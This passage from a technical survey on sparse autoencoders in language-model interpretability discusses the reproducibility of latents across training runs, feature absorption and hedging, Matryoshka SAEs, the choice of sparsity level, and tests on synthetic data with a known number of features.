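The share of unstable latents fell in some layers and rose in others, but the number of stable latents grew about 2.5-fold or more in all nine layers. So the total had not levelled off by a dictionary size of 65,536, even counting only latents that return in nearly every run. Reproducible latents are not necessarily separate features, though. If the training objective leads to the same splits every time, a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts could all be stable.

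The number of active latents has a clearer effect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity settings, on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, the share of stable latents was 64% with 64 latents active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256.

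Dead latents account for part of the collapse at 256, where 69% of the dictionary never fired, but not all of it, because only about 16% of the latents that fired regularly were stable. The layer may also be too narrow for so many active latents. With $m$ set to the 8,192 latents, the rule from the section on theory, $k\log(m/k)$, gives a required width of about 310 dimensions for 64 active latents, 530 for 128 and 890 for 256. These numbers are rough because the rule ignores constant factors, but with 256 active latents the activations may not determine a unique sparse description.

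### Latents that almost always return and latents that almost never do

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but the rates formed two peaks. Many latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few fell in between. If every latent had the same chance of returning, nearly all the rates would have been between 66% and 84%.

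The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The researchers switched off random latents of each kind, with four unstable ones for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different kinds of pattern. Automatically generated explanations of unstable latents often refer to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable latents more often respond to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

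Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents in their dictionaries tended to have no counterpart in any other run. But many other unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in every run, so rarity cannot be the only reason a latent fails to reappear in other runs.

### Similar performance with different latents

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 or 50 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but the match between the latents and those of the reference improved much more slowly with more data. The table applies Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared latents to dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a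 batch of tokens.

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. Most of these latents had a recognisable counterpart, but its direction was still too different to pass the 0.7 threshold.

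These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the two runs had begun from different random starting points.

Agreement between dictionaries can be meaningless if they shared a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of data points and which their developers had reported to be especially stable. The runs those developers compared all started from the same clusters of data, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When the runs had separate starting points, the design did not make them converge faster. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started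 from the same seed, so agreement within that collection is weak evidence that its latents are objective.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also proves that a dictionary trained on part of the data must approach the one trained on all of it if three conditions hold. The two training objectives must come together, which happens as the amount of data grows. All the best solutions must contain the same directions, apart from their order, and training must get close to one of those solutions. Runs can therefore disagree because several different dictionaries are equally good, or because training has not found the best one.

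### Why the runs disagree

One explanation is that the network has many more features than the dictionary has latents, so each run learns a different selection. Some unmatched latents look like real features that the other run missed. For example, a latent in one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 to it and seems to respond to fragments of words.

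However, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many latents still received high interpretability scores. Hardly any were stable, which supports treating stable latents as a product of what GPT-2 learned.

This explanation also has limits. Each of the 96 dictionaries had about 1,300 unstable latents, none of which returned in more than 4 of the other 95 runs, so together the runs must contain very roughly 25,000 different unstable latents, or more. If these were all real features, they would have to compete for about 1,300 places in each dictionary. Yet they were not particularly rare. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens has about 1.8 million examples in the billion tokens used for each run, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why a typical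 unstable latent is missing from other runs.

Alternatively, the runs may represent the same part of the activation space but divide it along different axes. For example, any three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild the circle of weekdays. If the directions in one run are rotated 60 degrees from those in the other, the closest pairs have a similarity of only 0.5. The runs then share no latents by the 0.7 criterion, although their latents span the same plane. Combining their latents would give a count of six for a single feature manifold.

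Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable latents in another run as in the first. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from another study, in which directions from different runs aligned weakly overall but more strongly within individual feature manifolds.

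The shared subspace is large, though. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents span about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. A subspace that large can also hold an enormous number of overlapping features, so a stable subspace does not imply a small feature count.

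A simulation in the same study shows that features in a shared subspace can be real even if no run identifies them. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the 20, the SAEs found the plane but not the features' directions within it, and the latents had a reappearance rate of only about 25%.

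Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary, where many directions lie close together, were more likely to reappear in other runs. They had expected these latents to be the least stable, because each run could rotate them differently. Crowding also predicted a latent's stability better than its firing frequency did. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next most similar latent hardly correlated at all. The matches are therefore probably genuine and not just neighbouring directions in a shared subspace. These results provide little evidence about unstable latents, which by definition have no match to test, but they make it less likely that crowding alone creates them.

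The disagreement may also come from imperfect training. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Longer training increased the overlap in their experiments. In *Aligned Training* (2026), tying the encoder and decoder more closely together during training made both ReLU and TopK dictionaries more consistent across seeds. The language model stayed the same, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the SAE's training.

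When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. They had more success by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Most unstable latents are therefore unnecessary for good reconstruction, which makes it unlikely that each represents an important missing feature.

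But some latents in the new dictionary drifted towards less reproducible directions during further training. This suggests that the training objective itself favours some unstable latents, even from a good starting point. For these small models, the evidence fits a mixture of arbitrary axes and imperfect training better than a huge pool of equally real features. It cannot rule out a long tail of much rarer features, because comparing runs can't reveal a feature that no run learns.

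EleutherAI's post suggested another cause of disagreement between seeds, called absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. The absorbed latents might differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption was probably not the main cause, because longer training and fewer active latents both increase it but made their runs agree more. They found no absorption in their dictionaries, but the available test was not designed for the kind of layer they studied.

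## Absorption and hedging: two ways latents miscount features

Absorption occurs when a specific latent keeps a more general one from firing. It distorts the numbers a feature count relies on, though it may not be the main reason that training runs disagree. Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents and mixes correlated features into one. Both can lower the training loss, so even an SAE that minimised its loss perfectly could show them.

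### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a layer has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", so the second never occurs without the first. Let $u$ be the direction of "starts with S" and $v$ the direction of "short". Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses a family of dictionaries with two latents for such a pair. The number $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

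| Latent | Encoder row | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| General ("starts with S") | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| Specific ("short") | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

For any other word that starts with S, the activation vector is $u$. Only the general latent fires, at 1, and the reconstruction is $u$. For "short", the vector is $u + v$, so the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent at 1. The reconstruction is

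$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v.$$

It is perfect for every value of $\delta$, because the specific latent supplies whatever the general latent leaves out. The sparsity penalty does change. If $p$ is the share of tokens with only the general feature and $q$ is the share with both, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big[\,p + q\,(2-\delta)\,\big],$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The table uses $p$ = 20% and $q$ = 5%, which is far too high for a real word but makes the effect easy to see.

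| $\delta$ | General latent's activation on "short" | Average penalty divided by λ | Tokens on which the general latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 20% |

Shi and colleagues point out that the calculation covers only this one family of dictionaries and lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises. The second limitation doesn't matter much. If every direction must have length 1, the specific latent has to fire at 1.41 under complete absorption, but the penalty still falls from 0.300 to 0.271.

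A training experiment also supports the calculation. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and their colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features, using the same frequencies as above for the general and the specific feature. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the fully absorbed solution when the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one. Absorption can therefore occur even when a dictionary has exactly one latent per feature.

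TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can fire on each token, and absorption frees a place for another latent. The researchers found absorption in these dictionaries too. It was often partial in less tidy data. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 on tokens where the general and specific features both had strength 1, but did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on tokens with both.

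### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a named property from the activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that detected the same first letter.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how many S words it catches with how often it is right when it fires, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe for "starts with S" classifies it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about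 as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent would have.

The researchers next switched off latents one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Switching off the "short" latent lowered this preference by more than 6 units, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent, not on the rest of it.

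Chanin and colleagues turned this test into an absorption rate, the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's usual latents activate and a single other latent represents the letter instead. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser (lower-L0) SAEs.

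The true absorption rates could be higher or lower than measured. The measure misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the general direction. But it also depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false-positive rate. It stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. Spelling may also be an extreme case, because a word's first letter never changes, while many general features usually but not always accompany a specific one.

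Absorption may partly explain why the Claude latents for brain science and tourist attractions failed to activate on so much relevant text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to check a latent for it. A researcher looks for inputs where a probe responds strongly but the latent does not, and where another active latent points partly along the probe's direction. The check requires labelled examples, so it can't find absorption of a feature that nobody has named.

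### Why narrow dictionaries hedge

A dictionary with only one latent for the same two features cannot show absorption, because it has no specific latent to take over. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the latent mixes the two features instead.

Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever "starts with S" is present, and that its direction is $u + g v$, where $g$ is the amount of "short" mixed in. On four fifths of these tokens "short" is absent, and the mixture causes a squared error of $g^2$. On the other fifth "short" is present, and the error is $(1-g)^2$. The average is

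$$E(g) = 0.8\,g^2 + 0.2\,(1-g)^2.$$

A pure "starts with S" latent ($g = 0$) has an error of 0.20, but the error is lowest at $g = 0.2$, where it is 0.16. The reconstruction loss therefore favours a latent that always includes a fifth of "short", although this amount is wrong on every token.

The same reasoning covers features that are merely correlated. The best reconstruction when the latent is silent is the average of the vectors on those tokens, which the decoder's offset can supply. The latent then needs to add only the difference between that average and the average on the tokens where it fires. For feature 2, this gives:

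| Relation between the features | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is absent | Amount of feature 2 in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 |

When the researchers trained a one-latent SAE on each case, the mixtures had the signs shown in the table. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, close to the 0.24 calculated for an encoder that also includes some of feature 2.

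A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging only for positively correlated features, where mixing in feature 2 makes the latent fire on extra tokens. Adding a second latent prevented hedging for both kinds of correlation. For "starts with S" and "short", however, a second latent would replace hedging with absorption.

### Testing for hedging in language models

If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the first latent. To test this, the researchers added 64 latents to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained both the extended and the original versions on another 250 million tokens. They measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. Absorption should not affect this measure, because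 it changes when the general latent fires, not its direction.

The dictionaries had between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was far greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at the largest width. In one case, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

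However, the low values at large widths do not show that these dictionaries contain little hedging in total, because the test adds only 64 latents at each width. That enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so in a wide dictionary the new latents can reveal only a small part of what is still missing. Measured hedging also grew with the number of added latents, up to about 250.

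### What happens to the count and the frequency list

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Reconstruction error when latents are too few |
| Grows as the dictionary | Widens | Narrows |
| Effect on the count | Small at first, but a general latent can end up dead although its feature exists | Too low, because one latent contains several features |
| Effect on the frequency list | General features look rarer than they are | Hidden features are missing from the list |

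Absorption can greatly lower a general feature's recorded frequency. Suppose "starts with S" is active on 5% of tokens, spread over 1,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that each single-word latent completely absorbs the general feature on its word. With latents for the 10 most common words, the general latent fires on 3.0% of tokens. With latents for the 100 most common, it fires on 1.5%, and with 500, on 0.5%, a tenth of the feature's true frequency, although the network hasn't changed. The "starts with S" direction is then spread over 500 latents that each seem to represent one word.

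The latents for individual words keep their correct frequencies, so absorption lowers the top of the frequency curve and leaves the rest unchanged. A researcher who estimated the tail exponent α from these frequencies could get too low a value and conclude that the tail is longer than it is.

Hedging can make the count too low in a narrow dictionary and then exaggerate how much it grows in a wider one. When the wider dictionary gives a hidden feature its own latent, the increase is real. But the old latents also change direction as they lose the parts that came from hidden features. A latent that contained 20 hidden features, each at 0.24 of the strength of its main feature, would have a similarity of only 0.68 to the main feature alone. By the 0.7 criterion for GPT-2, a clean latent for the main feature in the wider dictionary would count as novel, although the narrower dictionary already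 had a latent for that feature.

### Why no width avoids both

Narrowing a dictionary until it has no specific latents stops absorption, but it leaves many features without a latent and makes the remaining latents hedge. Widening the dictionary gives some of those features their own latents, which can then absorb the general ones. Shi and colleagues report that in the SAEBench benchmark, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in six of the seven SAE designs compared.

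A long tail of rare features makes it likely that a single dictionary has both absorption and hedging. Its "starts with S" latent might fail to activate on "short", which is common enough to have its own latent, while the "starts with S" direction mixes in parts of rarer S words that have none. If a network had finitely many features and a dictionary were wide enough to hold them all, hedging would disappear, but absorption could remain, as the experiment with four features and four latents shows.

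### Matryoshka SAEs

The design that escaped the trend in SAEBench is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides its latents into nested dictionaries, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full width. Each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \big)$$

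Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their total activation and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that level. The standard version sets every $\beta_m$ to 1. TopK versions leave out the penalty.

The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. Here the inner dictionary contains only the general latent, and the outer one contains both. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Since "short" makes up 5% of tokens in the example, this adds 0.05 to the average loss. With λ = 0.1, absorption reduces the penalties across the two dictionaries by only 0.01, so it now increases the total loss.

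Bussmann and colleagues saw absorption develop in ordinary dictionaries trained on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, its counterpart stopped firing on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B with 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka design produced much less absorption than an ordinary SAE but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. It scored best on five of eight measures in SAEBench with 65,000 latents.

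But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. In the example, the inner dictionary can cut its average error from 0.05 to 0.04 by mixing some of "short" into the general latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed reducing the weights of the inner dictionaries. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel with the right weights.

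One test of this used artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, each present on 15% of the tokens that had the general feature. An inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the three specific features had different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50%), no single weight worked for all of them. The best weight, 0.17, left slight absorption of the general feature by the rarest specific feature and slight hedging with the most common one.

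The researchers also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five nested levels for Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds for each setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE on several measures, including recognising known concepts from a few latents and avoiding splits. This weighting also did better on a test of whether switching off latents affects only the intended concept, but Shi and colleagues describe a later audit that recommends against using that test.

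### Choosing how many latents may fire

Even a dictionary of the right width can mix features if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, it still recovered many but also learned meaningless mixtures, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

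Reconstruction error does not reveal this mixing. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct features had 4.88. The researchers proved that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller example with two features active on average, mixing occurred even at an L0 of 1.8.

Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low, because raising L0 later does not fully repair the damage from a low value. Many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to the correct value of 11, whereas starting at 20 and decreasing to 11 produced the correct latents.

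For a real network, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the value at which the dictionary's directions overlap least on average, because mixtures that share features point in similar directions. This method gave the true value in the artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B it gave the L0 at which latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, many of the latents researchers have counted and compared are mixtures.

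A higher L0 also reduces absorption, but in the first-letter tests, latents in dictionaries with a high L0 fired on more of the wrong words as well as more of the right ones. The cleanest letter latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, so one value may not suit a whole model. Shi and colleagues report that on artificial data with known features, the latents' directions and their firing patterns are most accurate at different values of L0.

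### Keeping only the latents that recur

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a small core of useful latents that survives repeated training. They started from a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated how much each latent in the dictionary's innermost level affected the model's next-token predictions, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. Then they trained a new dictionary, keeping the encoder directions of these latents fixed and reinitializing everything else.

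After seven such cycles, 197 latents had been selected for the core in both of the last two cycles. New dictionaries built around them had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs at several values of L0. They also did better on RAVEL, a test of editing specific facts, but Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with almost untrained directions can match fully trained ones on that test. At the lowest L0, the latents became much harder to explain automatically.

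The 197 latents are not an estimate of how many features the layer has. The method considers only the core and the innermost level, so it could never select most of the dictionary. The result also depends on sparsity. With 20 to 80 latents active, few core latents survived from one cycle to the next, and with 640 active, training could collapse. The method does show that a small set of encoder directions can remain useful when everything else is trained from scratch. When the researchers tried a random core of the same size, the dictionary almost stopped using it during training.

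### When a merged latent may be correct

These remedies all assume that the dictionary should separate the features. Shi and colleagues object that the network itself may have merged them. They describe small networks that place correlated features close together because each then helps to reconstruct the other. A dictionary that gave two such features one latent would not match a list of properties in the data, but it might describe the network correctly. Choosing the L0 with the least overlap could also give the wrong answer in this case, since the correct directions would overlap.

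The objection is weakest for "short". Removing just the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the spelling task, so the model was using this direction for the first letter. Hedging is harder to judge. If an old latent loses part of its direction when new latents are added, the activations probably contain more than one pattern that can vary separately. But later layers might still treat those patterns as a single unit, and the hedging tests measured only how the latents' directions changed. A researcher could settle individual cases by changing one part at a time, such as the style-sheet direction without the "rel" direction, and checking whether each change affects the model's output differently.

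## Controlled tests: artificial data with a known number of features

Artificial data gives researchers a correct list of features to check a dictionary against, which nobody has for a trained network. A researcher makes up the list, gives each feature a direction and a firing frequency, and generates activation vectors by adding up the directions of the active features. SAEs then train on these vectors without access to the list. By training dictionaries of several widths, the researcher can check how much of the list they recover and whether anything visible changes when the width passes the true number of features. A reliable change at that point might also reveal how many features a real network has.

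### An early attempt to read off the number

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge looked for such signs in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture. Their artificial data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

To score a dictionary, they found the latent closest in direction to each true feature, then averaged these similarities over all 512 features. A score of 1 means that every feature has a latent pointing in exactly the same direction. Random directions would score about 0.2 with 512 latents and 0.27 with 100,000, so a wide dictionary can't get a high score by chance. But duplicate latents and latents that match no feature don't lower the score, so a high score doesn't show that the dictionary has the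 right number of latents.

With a suitable sparsity penalty, dictionaries between one and eight times as wide as the true list recovered nearly all of it. The researchers then proposed three signs of the true number that do not require the list:

- Dead latents almost never appeared until the dictionary was wider than the list.
- Once the dictionary was wide enough, there was a range of penalties over which the loss hardly changed.
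- Dictionaries of different widths should agree most when the narrower one has exactly the right width, since there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way to be right.

A weakness of the agreement test is that, on the artificial data, agreement seems to have peaked when the dictionary had about half as many features as the data. This may be because a narrow dictionary that learns only the most common features agrees with any wider one that also contains them.

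The team then studied a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and the results gave conflicting indications of the number of features. Even the widest dictionaries had no dead latents, which suggested more than 100,000 features. The loss fell sharply at about 1,000 latents and looked flat at around 32,000. Dictionaries of different widths never agreed closely.

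Conjecture's researchers called their evidence for the figure of 100,000 "very weak". Sharkey later strongly suspected that they had not trained the dictionaries for long enough. Their loss also divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty in wider dictionaries. Sharkey came to see this as a mistake. A weak penalty leaves few latents dead, so the absence of dead latents may have come from the loss rather than the model. Sharkey regretted publishing a specific number because many people had read too much into it. In a 2023 follow-up on a much smaller model, the results looked more like those for artificial data, and the team very tentatively put the count for a layer of 64 neurons at 512 or more.

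Dead latents can also wrongly suggest that a dictionary has more latents than the model has features. Most latents in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, but the dictionary still lacked latents for many things the model had learned.

### Useful latents without new features

These signs depend on the assumption that further latents are useless once a dictionary has one for every feature. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) constructs a case where this assumption is false.

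Their data consists of two clusters in 100 dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2 from it. To generate a point, the researchers choose a centre by coin flip and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. An SAE with only two latents learns this solution when the penalty weight λ is between about 1 and 3.

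The researchers compared the best dictionary of this kind with an untrained one that had 1,000 latents. They drew its directions at random from the same two clusters and adjusted only the scale of its encoder for each penalty weight. The random dictionary had a lower loss for most penalty weights up to about 7, above which the two-latent dictionary almost never fires. More training data would not change the result, because the random dictionary does not depend on a training sample.

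The random dictionary wins because each point is mostly noise. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which the centre contributes 4 and the noise 100. If a point extends a distance $z$ along a latent's direction, then firing that latent by the best amount lowers the loss by

$$\left(z - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $z$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. With λ = 1, the table compares the latent that points at the correct centre with the best of many random latents. The distances for random latents are rough estimates.

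| Latent | Typical distance $z$ | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Points at the correct centre | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random directions | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Wide SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the two clusters also settled on solutions with many active latents. As the dictionary widened further, the error would keep falling, and stitching would probably classify many of the extra latents as novel. The data would still contain only two clusters, so growth in the number of useful latents does not prove that there are more features to find. It is unclear how often this happens in language models, because noise accounts for 96% of the squared length in this example and nobody knows the share for a real layer.

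The same researchers also found features that stay missing even in a wide dictionary. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Using labelled sentences, they found directions at one point in the model for the repeated name (John) and for the other name (Mary). SAEs trained at that point often had a latent for nearly every name that could appear as the other name. But no SAE had latents for more than 22 of the dataset's 216 names as the repeated name, even though the widest dictionary had 8,192 latents.

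The directions for repeated names were slightly shorter, which may be enough to explain the gap. In artificial data where two sets of features were equally common but differed in strength, SAEs found the stronger ones much more easily, although the difference disappeared under a looser matching criterion. The number of features found can therefore level off while others are still missing.

### Recovery when some features are rare

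Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave every SAE the correct width and L0. The rule from the theory section, $k\log(m/k)$, gives about 100 dimensions for this many features, so the data is close to the limit of what any sparse method could separate.

They tested four designs, including JumpReLU, in which each latent fires only above a learned threshold. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to at least one latent was above 0.8.

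| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK had recovered around five times as many features as the others. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, and none were from the long tail. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

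If each dictionary had recovered exactly the most frequent features, the frequency range implies the following cut-offs.

| Share of the list recovered | Frequency of the rarest recovered feature | Share of all feature occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 in 35 | 55% |
| 43% | 1 in 1,100 | 99% |

TopK could therefore have accounted for nearly every feature occurrence while missing more than half of the features. The rarer half of the features makes up only 0.7% of occurrences in this experiment, compared with about 8% for 3,200 features that follow Zipf's law.

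Other methods may do better on rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a different procedure to work out which latents should fire, and reports an F1 score of about 0.95 on the rarest quarter of the features in its test. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) isolates the effect of frequency by fixing the feature directions and assigning firing probabilities from power laws with four exponents.

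### Dictionaries with random parts

On artificial data, researchers can identify a poor dictionary by comparing it with the list of known features. To test whether the usual evaluations would also identify one on a language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained deliberately handicapped SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. A third version had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only each latent's firing threshold and direction, not which patterns it responded to.

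The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 latents active. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a known concept (0.5 is chance). Editing measures how well changes to latents alter one fact without affecting others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
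| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents kept near their random starting directions were also almost as easy to explain as fully trained ones, with an interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Some of them responded to recognisable themes, such as measurements or words for kindness. Yet in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a given feature's direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction. A latent can therefore be interpretable without matching a feature, so the number of interpretable latents in a dictionary is not a count of features.

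Even with this handicap, these latents could learn a good deal about real features, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Raising the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to such a feature, lowered explained variance to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. Full training also gave significantly better results in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing. The evaluations therefore detect some of what training adds, but the gaps are small.

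### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a standard test that resembles language models more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only if its parent, "dog", is present. Features with the same parent never occur together. The data also has random correlations between features.

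No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched. Linear probes trained with the correct labels scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate cleanly.

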